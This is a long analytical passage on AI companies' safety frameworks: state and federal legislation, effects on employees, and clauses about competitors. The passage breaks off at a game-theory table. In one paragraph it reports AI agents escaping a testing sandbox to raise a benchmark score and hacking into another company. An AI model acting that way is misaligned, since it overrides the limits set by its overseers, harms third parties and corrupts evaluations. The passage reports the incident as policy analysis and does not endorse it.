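Companies used voluntary commitments in the argument over California's SB 1047. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill would have imposed duties on developers of the largest models, on the companies whose computers train them and on auditors. It would also have required a "kill switch" so that a developer could fully shut down a dangerous model.

OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener in August 2024. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that rules for AI should come from the federal government, and pointed to what the Biden administration was already doing. He wrote that the White House had "secured voluntary commitments around AI safety and evaluations" from leading companies, including OpenAI, and also cited an executive order and three international agreements. Voluntary commitments were therefore one part of OpenAI's case against a binding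 law, but they were separate from the company's own framework.

Wiener used the same commitments to argue for the bill. Techyes' *OpenAI exec says California’s AI safety bill might slow progress* reported his reply that the bill asked large AI companies to do "what they've already committed to doing". Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported that he also said OpenAI had not criticized a single provision. A company that has publicly promised to test for catastrophic risks cannot easily call such testing unreasonable, but it can still object to being liable if it fails, or to having another state's legislature decide the details.

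Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security". That objection does not imply that voluntary commitments were enough. The industry had also lobbied hard against the bill, so the veto is weak evidence that the commitments had reassured him. Senator Scott Wiener was not reassured. In a statement from his office, he called the companies' commitments "admirable" but said that such commitments are unenforceable and "rarely work out well for the public".

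A year later Newsom signed SB 53, Senator Scott Wiener's next attempt. It requires large developers to publish a framework but does not require a kill switch. Wiener's office said the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments to establish a level playing field". Anthropic endorsed it shortly before it became law. The law made other companies publish what Anthropic already published, and Anthropic may have supported it to make the whole industry safer, to lose less business to careless rivals, or both. Innes and Sam list a similar motive among those economists have proposed for voluntary environmental action: a company already ahead can gain from standards that raise its rivals' costs.

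CSIS found that the most demanding bills in the American states had failed and that those resembling existing industry practice had become law. For example, legislators added a requirement for outside evaluators to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final version. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also began with this requirement and lost it after fierce opposition. Illinois kept the requirement in SB 315, so industry practice has not limited the law in every state.

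Companies also shaped the bills by proposing their own texts. In 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Model Transparency Framework as a recommendation to legislators. CSIS considers it and the Seoul commitments the lightest of the nine approaches it compared. Anthropic's framework was the only one without security requirements, such as protection against theft of a model's weights, even though the company's own policy includes them.

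However, the resemblance between the laws and the frameworks does not show that companies dictated the laws. CSIS attributes the resemblance to a small group of companies, academics and campaigners who took part in several processes at once. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for instance, supported SB 1047 and then helped lead work on the European Union's code for advanced AI. Many of these people wanted companies to have frameworks because they thought this would reduce risk. They had also seen companies produce frameworks, which made the requirement look feasible.

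The case that frameworks delayed law is even weaker at the federal level. The Trump administration opposed regulation because it wanted the United States to win a race with China, and it would probably have done so even if no company had published a framework. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model because the model could find large numbers of software vulnerabilities. The White House then considered reviewing the most capable systems before release, but its executive order in June set up only a voluntary arrangement. That same month, the government used export controls to block non-US citizens from accessing Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. Anthropic's framework, the oldest in the industry, did not reassure the administration enough to prevent the export controls.

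The American public still wants rules. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll of 1,690 adults, in which 89% supported compulsory disclosure of safety tests and 89% supported independent review before the most powerful systems are deployed. When asked about the regulations that AI companies had proposed for themselves, 43% said the main purpose was to benefit the companies, only 9% said it was to protect the public, and a third said they did not know enough to answer.

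This is evidence against the idea that frameworks have satisfied the public, but it is weaker than the survey numbers make it seem. People can support a rule in a survey without doing anything to get it passed. In the model of Maxwell and colleagues, companies can pre-empt a law that most people would like if too few people will pay to campaign for it. Also, Verasight asked about companies' proposals for law, which people may judge differently from the companies' safety frameworks.

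### Anthropic's leaked bill

By October 2026 the dispute had moved from whether to have a federal law to how strong it should be. On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model that posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model.

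Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check the companies' models. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the result. The draft would also have overridden some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, the areas where states had been most active.

Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in July. Shakeel Hashim, writing in Transformer, argued that Anthropic's version was weaker because evaluators could certify themselves and because the government would find it much harder to block a model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Many critics were angrier than they might have been with another company because Anthropic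 had built its reputation on calling for tough rules.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, publicly defended the draft. He said it put ideas the company had openly advocated for months into legislative language, for a few congressional offices that had wanted to see them in that form. The draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted. The company thought federal law should override state law only narrowly, and only in return for a very strong national standard, but some members of Congress would not vote for a bill that left every state free to regulate. Cimino defended the court's role as a guard against abuse of a substantial power, and said the company had taken the damage thresholds from California law. He promised to revise the wording on state laws and conceded that the thresholds probably needed another look.

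Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, answered these points one by one in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He denied that the draft was a very strong standard. Cimino had compared the blocking power with emergency powers over dangerous workplaces and chemicals. Mowshowitz replied that mistakes with advanced AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards. He added that the company's chosen evaluator would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. He accepted that officials might abuse such a power, but thought Anthropic was putting its business interests first.

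It is reasonable to compare the draft with either the FRONTIER Act or existing law. It looks weak next to the FRONTIER Act, but it would have given the federal government a formal power to block dangerous models, which until then it had improvised with export controls. Overriding state laws would have been a real and immediate loss, however, while the new power might never have been used. Anthropic was asking for a law, so the episode fits a company trying to settle the law's terms better than it fits simple pre-emption. Anthropic did not succeed that autumn. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) reported that by early December Congress had three major proposals before it, none of which would override stronger state laws.

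### What the laws require

SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply directly to large developers. The EU's AI Act sets broad duties for providers of the most capable models, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives signatories a detailed way to meet those duties. The table is based on CSIS's comparison.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, by developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million | Same as California | Trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, or designated by the European AI Office |
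| Published framework | Required, with redactions allowed | Required, with redactions allowed | Required, in summary if necessary |
| Outside evaluation | Optional, but the company must disclose whether it used any | Optional, with the same disclosure | Required, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the company cannot find suitable experts |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to life | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
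| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Removed before the final text | Basic measures, backed by a separate EU directive |
| Risks beyond catastrophe | No | No | Yes, including violations of fundamental rights |

All three sets of rules leave the company to write its own framework. The company sets its thresholds and the safeguards that go with them, within risk categories chosen by the legislators or the drafters of the Code. The European rules are the broadest and the only ones that normally require outside evaluation. During the drafting, industry representatives complained that this requirement went beyond the AI Act, and Bengio answered that companies should not "grade their own homework".

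The biggest change under these laws is the penalty for breaking a commitment. Previously, a company that ignored its own framework risked embarrassment and perhaps a claim that it had deceived its customers. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The developer must also publish and justify any material change within 30 days, which should make it harder to revise a framework quietly. A $1 million fine is small for a company of this size, but an official finding that it had broken its safety rules could hurt it far more by damaging its reputation and losing it contracts.

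This encourages companies to keep their promises, but also to make weaker ones. Suppose one company promises to test its models every three months and another promises to test them "as appropriate". If both let six months pass, only the first has clearly broken its promise. The first company therefore faces more legal risk, even though it may well have the better safety programme, and a sensible lawyer would advise it to adopt the second company's wording.

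### The compliance documents

Companies can manage this exposure by writing two documents, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its official framework under SB 53 and its public summary under the EU Code. OpenAI describes it as meeting "baseline legal requirements", and covers practices that go beyond the law in its Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI separates the documents because it wants the voluntary framework to be free to develop with the science and to use definitions that do not depend on legal thresholds for computing power. This is a fair reason, since a company that had to defend every experimental idea in court would probably publish fewer of them. But the separation also leaves the more ambitious promises in the document that regulators have less power to enforce. Regulators still have some recourse, because SB 53 also forbids materially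 misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

OpenAI's compliance document gives some support to the worry about smaller promises. Its section on safety mitigations is less than a page long and uses the word "appropriate" four times. In that section, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable. It also says that, as a precaution, it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, but it does not promise to do so again. The Preparedness Framework is blunter in places. For example, it commits OpenAI to halting development at the Critical threshold.

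In other respects, the law made OpenAI go further than its own Preparedness Framework. The compliance document covers incidents that kill more than 50 people, whereas the framework focuses on those that kill thousands. The document also covers harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, which the EU Code includes and the American laws do not. OpenAI has no risk tiers for manipulation yet and calls its approach "exploratory". Still, it had to name the risk and say publicly how little it had worked out, which it might not have done voluntarily.

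It is too early to tell whether liability has weakened the voluntary frameworks. Five months after SB 53 became law, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but the timing is weak evidence that liability was the reason. Anthropic already had a separate compliance document, so the law gave it less reason to weaken the voluntary one, and it explained the change by pointing to its rivals' behaviour. Better evidence would be a company with only one document removing specific deadlines and numbers soon after they became enforceable.

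### Company rules as legal standards

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied a similar process in American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but was vague about what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded by creating anti-discrimination policies, equal-opportunity offices and internal complaint procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended these measures to one another until they became the normal sign of a fair employer. Judges then began to accept them as evidence of fairness. Edelman called such law "endogenous" because the organizations it regulates help determine what it means.

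In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues examined 1,024 federal decisions in discrimination cases between 1965 and 1999. Judges increasingly deferred to employers' internal structures, such as complaints procedures, and sometimes inferred that an employer had not discriminated merely because such a structure existed. They were most likely to defer when the person suing had little power. A judge who asks only whether a complaints procedure exists will treat a useless one the same as an excellent one.

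Much of this sequence has already taken place in AI, where frameworks spread across the industry before any law required them. The final step was more direct than in employment law, because legislators wrote the frameworks into statutes instead of leaving judges to recognize them gradually. The two upper tiers for biological and chemical weapons in OpenAI's compliance document repeat the High and Critical thresholds of its Preparedness Framework almost word for word. Californian officials are now to judge whether OpenAI has kept its commitments by thresholds it chose voluntarily in 2025.

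In that sense the industry is writing its own standard, though not all of it. Companies did not ask for the EU's coverage of fundamental rights or for compulsory outside evaluation in Illinois, and most of the laws require them to report incidents to officials. These duties go beyond the company's own document and produce information that a regulator could use to challenge it. Employees in Edelman's cases often lacked such information.

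Whether Edelman's process goes further depends on what officials and judges do with a framework when something goes wrong. They could ask whether the company had a framework and followed it. That would close the gap between policy and practice that Meyer and Rowan described, but a company could pass with ineffective tests. Or they could ask whether a competent developer would have relied on those tests, which is closer to how courts treat negligence by doctors and engineers. To judge that, they would need a standard from outside the company. Most of the people who know enough to write such a standard currently work for the companies or advise them.

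## What do frameworks do for the people who work at AI companies?

AI companies compete hard to hire the experts who could judge their frameworks. Some of these people think the technology they are building could cause a catastrophe. A framework may help a company recruit and keep them. It may also settle their doubts about the work. This is a separate effect, since someone can stay for the salary and remain uneasy. A framework may also help teams with different priorities build the same safeguards. The evidence is most detailed for this last effect, though it comes mainly from one person.

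### Coordinating work across departments

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of frameworks. He began advising Anthropic on its policy about a year after the company adopted it, and joined full-time in January 2025. He then led the rewrite that became version 3.0. On the day Anthropic released it, in February 2026, he published a long personal account of what the earlier versions had done inside the company.

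Karnofsky's main example is Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get a model to help with something it should refuse. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to jailbreak for help with chemical and biological weapons without something very like the policy. Researchers prioritized the classifiers that screen questions and answers largely because the policy had created pressure for them.

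Building the classifiers was only part of the work. Engineers had to fit them into the systems that serve customers, keep them fast and cheap enough to run, and adjust those systems whenever the classifiers changed. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and decide who could have an exemption. Partner companies that offer Claude on their own platforms had to run the same protections. These jobs fell to people with different managers, deadlines and opinions about what was dangerous. Karnofsky thinks that without the policy, only some of these people would have made the defences a priority, and the defences would have been weak because so many things have to go right.

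The policy told employees what the company was trying to achieve. The Responsible Scaling Officer took part in decisions that might affect the goal and met regularly with people from many departments. Suppose a safety team asks a product team to add a filter that slows the model's answers. The product team can reply that speed matters more if the filter is only the safety team's preference. But if everyone knows the company has publicly promised the protection and its leaders support the promise, the product team has to explain why it is putting the promise at risk.

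Karnofsky attributes most of the policy's effect to this shared knowledge rather than to the threat of a pause. In his view, the old policy worked because anyone who endangered a publicly declared goal met with friction and might have to answer to someone senior, though it never made people sacrifice every other objective to the safeguards. He expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and performance reviews to remain a strong incentive now that the promise to pause is gone. He concedes that the prospect of having to stop training models was a stronger incentive, and that people at Anthropic have debated whether the new roadmap of safety goals will be as powerful without it.

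The two explanations are hard to separate because until February 2026 Anthropic had both the public goal and the promise to pause. Its leaders may have supported the goal so firmly because missing it could have delayed a model. Karnofsky also had reasons to favour his own explanation. He had argued for about a year that Anthropic should drop the promise, and he is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. The goals Anthropic has set since the revision will be a better test. If it meets difficult ones on time without the threat of a pause, Karnofsky is probably right.

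Karnofsky is more convincing because he also describes what went badly. The policy led Anthropic to concentrate on protecting its model weights, especially by limiting how quickly data could leave its network. He considered this a reasonable bet, but worried that it had drawn effort away from duller measures that protect against many kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about what the published security standard required, so it could do little to coordinate their work. Some thought it required preventing even skilled employees with authorized access to the weights from stealing them, while others thought it did not cover such employees.

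The urgency of the earlier work disappeared at the next safety level, which required protection against state-backed attackers, a standard that seemed unreachable. Karnofsky concluded that a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable, just as a runner gets a faster time by aiming for a personal record than for a world record.

Meyer and Rowan doubted that formal rules coordinate much of what organizations do. The jailbreak defences are a good counterexample, because staff understood the goal and could reach it, but the security work fits Meyer and Rowan's view better. Karnofsky thinks frameworks work mostly through employees who take them seriously, so a company has to hire such people before its framework can coordinate anything.

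### Attracting people who fear the technology

Before it had a framework, Anthropic could already recruit people who worried about AI. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) describes his time there between October 2022 and May 2023. He had an offer from Anthropic but was leaning towards a two-month contract at OpenAI. In a casual chat, he told one of Anthropic's co-founders that governments would do nothing about AI until it was far too late. The co-founder replied that serious people in Washington were watching closely and trusted him. Vendrov now thinks this was the moment he decided to join. He was writing from memory about one junior job, but his story shows that an executive's private assurance can persuade people to join, as people later said the written policy did.

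Safety-minded people also joined after the policy existed, for reasons not necessarily connected with it. Joe Carlsmith had led a team at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, that investigated the risks of advanced AI. He left in late 2025 to help design Claude's character at Anthropic. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) gives his views on whether people focused on safety should work at such companies at all. He clearly thought the move needed explaining, even though Anthropic had the oldest framework in the industry.

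The strongest claim about recruitment came from critics of the February 2026 revision. One wrote that many people had relied on the promise to pause, and had even made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky guessed that there was some truth in this, but he was surprised at how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what and who had acted on it. He could not recall a case himself. This is weak evidence that such cases are rare, because people who regret a career choice may not want to say so publicly, especially to the person who led the revision. The claim is plausible, but the critics offered few examples even though they had every reason to produce them.

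Experiments on other kinds of work show that an employer's good intentions can attract people. For the first of two experiments in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, Burbano (2016) posed as a company hiring on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do very small jobs. She asked workers for the lowest pay they would accept, up to 30 cents, for a minute of interpreting images. Some first read about the company's charitable giving. In the final sample of 434, these workers asked for about 12% less on average, though the difference was only marginally significant. Workers with perfect ratings responded most strongly. Without the message, they asked for about seven cents more than other workers, and with it only about one cent more.

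Burbano's second experiment was with a real start-up that was hiring on Elance, a site for freelancers. The 79 applicants in the sample named their own price for a data-entry job. Those who had read that the company wanted to have a positive impact on the community and the environment bid $73 on average, 44% less than the $131 the others bid. When Burbano excluded extreme bids and adjusted for differences between the applicants, the gap fell to about $30. The message also mentioned excellent customer service, so she could not be certain which part had lowered the bids.

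Economists have also studied how a company's social mission affects who applies to work there. Chicago Booth's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire* describes an experiment in which Daniel Hedblom, Brent Hickman and John List set up a data-collection company and hired 170 part-time workers in 12 American cities. Among people who had asked about the job, 26% more took an interest when the company's emails said the work would benefit underprivileged children. Offering $15 an hour instead of $11 had a somewhat larger effect, increasing interest by 33%. The people attracted by the social mission also worked faster and for longer hours.

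These results carry over to AI companies only in part. Burbano's applicants were considering short jobs for strangers, while AI researchers are choosing where to spend years of their careers, often with several well-paid offers, and can ask friends inside a company whether it means what it says. Still, in her second experiment, the start-up only stated its intentions, without evidence of good works, and the bids fell anyway. If AI researchers respond at all similarly, a company could attract them with a framework it had not yet carried out.

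Burbano's survey suggests that workers responded to charitable giving because they took it as a sign that the employer was trustworthy and would treat them well. A framework could therefore attract people with no particular fear of AI. It could also put some people off, because it concerns harm that the company's own product might do, whereas the charities in these experiments had nothing to do with the work.

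A company has a reason not to say that its framework helps it recruit. Cassar and Meier (2018), in *Intentions for Doing Good Matter for Doing Well*, argue that charitable incentives can backfire when workers think the employer is using the incentives for profit. In their experiment, according to Chicago Booth, about 3,000 temporary workers wrote three advertising slogans and could then write three more. When the employer offered no donation to charity, 61% of the workers wrote the extra slogans, compared with 52% when it made one. Making the donation conditional on the extra work reduced the number by a further 6%. If AI researchers are as suspicious, a framework that listed recruitment among its purposes would probably attract fewer of them. A company that leaves this purpose out may have done so deliberately, or it may never have thought of it.

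### Settling doubts about building it

Someone who believes that advanced AI could be catastrophic needs a reason to help build it. An if-then commitment offers a good one, because the company promises to stop if the danger arrives before the safeguards are ready. It can also satisfy people who disagree about how near the danger is, since an engineer who thinks it is decades away loses nothing by agreeing to stop when it comes, and a colleague who expects it next year gets the protection they want. In 2023 Karnofsky hoped that conditional pauses would win broad public support for this reason, and the same logic applies inside a company.

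There is some testimony that Anthropic's staff thought of the policy in this way. After the February 2026 revision, a long-standing critic of the company wrote that employees had told them on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound Anthropic "to a mast", an allusion to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the ship's mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The critic had been asking about an alleged promise that Anthropic would not advance AI capabilities. Employees disputed that the company had made this promise, and in almost every conversation they contrasted it with the scaling policy, which they called an explicit commitment to which the critic should hold the company.

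This is one person's recollection, written during an argument. But Karnofsky, who was arguing the other side, agreed that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was irrevocably binding itself to the policy, and said the company was responsible for that. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned in the text that it might drop key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones.

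The disagreement was partly about what it means for a policy to be clear. Critics were now quoting another participant's earlier defence of the policy. That participant said they had only meant that the text stated plainly when Anthropic would pause, not that Anthropic would never change it. An employee, or a listener who wanted reassurance, could easily have missed the difference.

The conversations show what employees told an outsider who was challenging them, which is not quite the same as what settled their own doubts. People under criticism use the best argument available, but an employee who repeatedly cites a promise to defend an employer has probably come to rely on it to some extent. When Anthropic dropped the promise, those employees had to find another justification, accept the company's reasons for the change, or leave.

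### Doubts that remained

Some people left companies that had frameworks because they doubted their employer's commitment to safety. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024, five months after the company published its Preparedness Framework. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic the same month. A document listing thresholds and safeguards could not resolve his concern about how OpenAI set its priorities.

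The most widely read resignation came in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and both companies had frameworks for nearly all of that time. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reports that his post announcing his departure drew 159 million views and made the danger of human extinction a mainstream topic. By November, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) was describing a bitter split between Anthropic and the safety movement that had helped create it.

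A few resignations from companies with thousands of employees do not show that frameworks fail to keep worried staff, since employees who stay because of a framework do not announce it. A more informative test would compare departures among safety researchers before and after February 2026 with those at a rival whose framework had not changed.

Many more employees expressed their concerns without leaving. On July 28, 2026, staff at leading AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures that day, and Willison (2026) put the number at 1,324 by August 2. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that the signatories wanted the US government to help build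 the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary.

The letter came a week after news of the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a locked testing environment to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. The agents also hacked into a second company, Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the incident forced OpenAI to pause its training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that companies might have to pace development to give society time to prepare.

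The letter had support from company leaders, so it should not be read as a staff revolt. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI endorsed the letter's aim. Signing therefore took less courage than it would have if the companies had objected. The letter is better evidence of what employees thought a single company's framework could not do. An engineer may trust their employer to keep every promise and still worry about competitors, which the framework does not bind. Anthropic had made much the same point when it gave up its promise to pause even if its competitors did not.

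### Does reassurance quiet criticism?

If a framework makes employees feel better about their work, they may become less watchful, which would undermine the framework's stated aim. Thompson (2026) makes a similar argument about the company as a whole in *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*. He thinks Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively, and even to challenge the US government. This resembles what psychologists call moral licensing, where individuals feel freer to do something bad after doing something good.

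*When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (List and Momeni, 2021) tested for moral licensing with more than 1,500 workers. The economists hired people online to transcribe images and made cheating easy. According to a Quartz report on an earlier version, workers received 10% of their pay in advance and were also paid for any image they marked as illegible. Some workers were told that the employer would donate to UNICEF's education programmes. The share who shirked was 24% higher when the employer told workers about its charitable work.

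The effect depended on how the employer described the donation. The working paper by List and Momeni covered more than 3,000 workers and found a 20% increase in shirking overall. Chicago Booth reports a 30% increase when the employer said it was donating on the workers' behalf, which may have let them feel they had done the good deed themselves.

Burbano and Chiles (2018), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, found the opposite. They hired online workers to make market research calls, leave five voicemails each and report the results. The researchers secretly owned the phone numbers, so they could tell which reports were false. Workers who had read about the employer's social responsibility misreported 0.65 fewer calls on average, slightly better than the 0.54 reduction from signing an honour code. Neither measure reduced false claims for bonuses.

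Burbano and Chiles attribute the difference partly to wording. They note that the main results in List and Momeni's working paper were statistically significant only when the employer donated "on behalf of all workers", which they think is not how most companies talk. In their own survey of about 200 full-time employees, people who thought the employer was doing good felt worse about lying to it and did not feel they were doing good themselves.

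Employees at AI companies may be closer to List and Momeni's workers in this respect. A safety researcher at Anthropic can easily believe that working there is itself a good deed, because the company's founders argue that careful people should be the ones building the technology. Licensing seems most likely when people see their job this way.

However, both experiments measured whether people cheated their employer, and the more important question at an AI company is whether they challenge it. An employee who feels obliged to a responsible employer might report a bad test result to a manager more honestly, yet hesitate to tell a regulator if the manager ignores it. Nobody has run the equivalent experiment at an AI company, so the case that frameworks quiet criticism depends on analogy and on the employees who cited the policy when an outsider challenged them.

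There is more direct evidence that written promises help critics. When Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards in 2025, it published a report explaining why it thought they were adequate. Karnofsky says that when colleagues have since proposed changing the classifiers or granting an exemption, someone has often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. He thinks this discourages changes that increase risk but doesn't forbid them. Revising the policy itself was also slow, taking a year from when he began pushing for the new version in February 2025.

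Outside critics have used the promises too. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, published a list of nine complaints about Anthropic, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Two of them were that the company had abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risks were under control, and that its separate compliance document had no binding rules about models used inside the company. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied publicly and at length. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled some of the other matters better, but defended both of these decisions as necessary for flexibility. Vaguer promises might not have drawn such a detailed reply, but Anthropic did not restore the commitment.

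The same commitment in a framework can reassure an employee and help a critic. An Anthropic engineer who thinks a new model is too dangerous can still object that a risk report is poor or that the company has missed a goal on its roadmap. Before February 2026, the engineer could also have cited the company's promise to stop. Karnofsky would reply that the promise made honest objections harder, because finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have halted the company's work, and he felt enormous pressure to avoid that finding.

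## What do frameworks tell rival companies?

A company can use its framework to tell competitors that it will hold back if they do. It can also tell them that it will not be left behind, usually by reserving the right to relax its safeguards if a rival presses ahead without any. Anthropic does both in one document. Whether a rival believes the offer of restraint depends largely on how much the company would lose by going back on it.

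### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and is not bound by it. A costly signal is believable because a sender who did not mean it would have to give up too much to send it. A chief executive's statement to an interviewer that safety comes first is cheap talk. Keeping a finished model off the market for four months is a costly signal if a company that cared only about profit would not have done the same.

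A framework that a company can revise falls somewhere between the two. Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's trustees. Anthropic has to publish the new version by the day it takes effect, but it doesn't need any competitor's agreement, so a rival would be unwise to treat the policy as a contract.

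A company can still lose trust by revising its framework. Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026 took a year and angered many of the people who had trusted the company most. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change openly, but argued that it had broken promises people relied on, and that this made future trust between AI companies harder. If he is right, when a company withdraws one promise, rivals trust its next one less. This is a fairly weak restraint, because companies are most tempted to withdraw a promise when a great deal of money or power is at stake.

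Carrying out a framework is the expensive part. A company has to pay testers, sometimes delay a release, and run filters that annoy paying customers. Rivals can see some of this, and they learn more from it than from the framework's text.

### What the clauses on competitors say

METR included an escape clause when it first proposed frameworks in 2023. It worried that cautious companies would slow down while incautious ones went as fast as they could, so it suggested that a company could keep building more powerful models if it thought the risk from other developers was unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways of preventing that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The company would have to tell its employees, board and the government that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe.

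This would have made the exit clause embarrassing to use, which was a good feature. Karnofsky now thinks the wording assumed too much about how clearly tests would reveal danger. He also doubts that invoking one today would alarm anyone. He worries that other developers would instead learn that a company can scrap its commitments once they become inconvenient enough.

OpenAI added a narrower exit clause to version 2 of its framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to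 support the claim that they are.

OpenAI says the last condition is meant to avoid a race to the bottom, and it would help, because a company that must stay more careful than its least careful rival cannot start the race by undercutting that rival. But the condition sets no other minimum. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 95% of dangerous requests and a careless rival's stop 20%. OpenAI could cut its own to 30% and still satisfy this condition. It would then be relying on its own judgment that the cut had not meaningfully increased overall risk, which the rival had already raised.

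Google DeepMind's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) calls the safety of frontier models "a global public good" and says that some of its protections would work for society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". This invites other organizations to adopt similar protections, but the company does not promise to hold back if they do.

Google DeepMind also takes account of its rivals when it decides whether a model is safe enough to release. For models that could help people cause harm deliberately, it may consider what is already publicly available. Google reasons that if other models are about as capable and have few protections, its own release probably adds little risk. It may similarly accept security against theft that matches what others apply to comparable models. OpenAI has to keep stronger protections than the careless rival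 and announce what it is doing, but Google attaches neither condition to this comparison. A careless release by one company could therefore make it easier for Google to approve its own, without any formal exception.

Anthropic's framework has included an appendix on competitors since version 3.0. Two of the appendix's three promises concern "highly capable" models. Anthropic defines these as models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that coincide with a doubling in the pace of AI progress, plausibly because AI is doing the research.

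If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it promises to delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses if Anthropic stops believing it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at or near that level can make such an argument, it promises to match or exceed their precautions, again delaying if necessary. Finally, it promises to make a significant effort to catch up, without necessarily delaying anything, when a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost.

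The appendix does not commit Anthropic to any delay in a close race where at least one serious competitor is careless, or where nobody can tell how careful that competitor is. This is probably the most common situation. Anthropic admits that it often won't know which scenario applies. When it first published the appendix in February 2026, it did not mention pausing in other circumstances. In April it added that it "would strongly consider" doing so, and described that month's changes as mostly clarifications.

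Uncertainty about rivals therefore leads OpenAI to stay cautious but leaves Anthropic free to proceed. OpenAI keeps its safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival has released something dangerous, whereas Anthropic delays a highly capable model only if it has good evidence about its rivals. However, Anthropic plans to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever other companies do.

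Karnofsky describes the appendix as an attempt to signal intentions rather than to solve a coordination problem, and thinks its benefits and drawbacks are both fairly small. He opposed a firmer promise that Anthropic would pause whenever it lacked evidence that its competitors were taking some precaution. Competitors' precautions are very hard to observe, and he feared that Anthropic would be stuck with a costly pause that nobody thought was a good idea.

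Even the promise to delay when Anthropic is ahead may not lead to a long delay. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, CA23 (2026) expects the company to end up less than a month ahead.

### A game with two companies

A simple game helps show when an offer of restraint could work. Two companies each decide whether to hold back until their safeguards are ready or to proceed without them. The illustrative numbers below show how much each company values each outcome, with the first company's value listed first.

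| | Second company holds back | Second company proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **First company holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **First company proceeds** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

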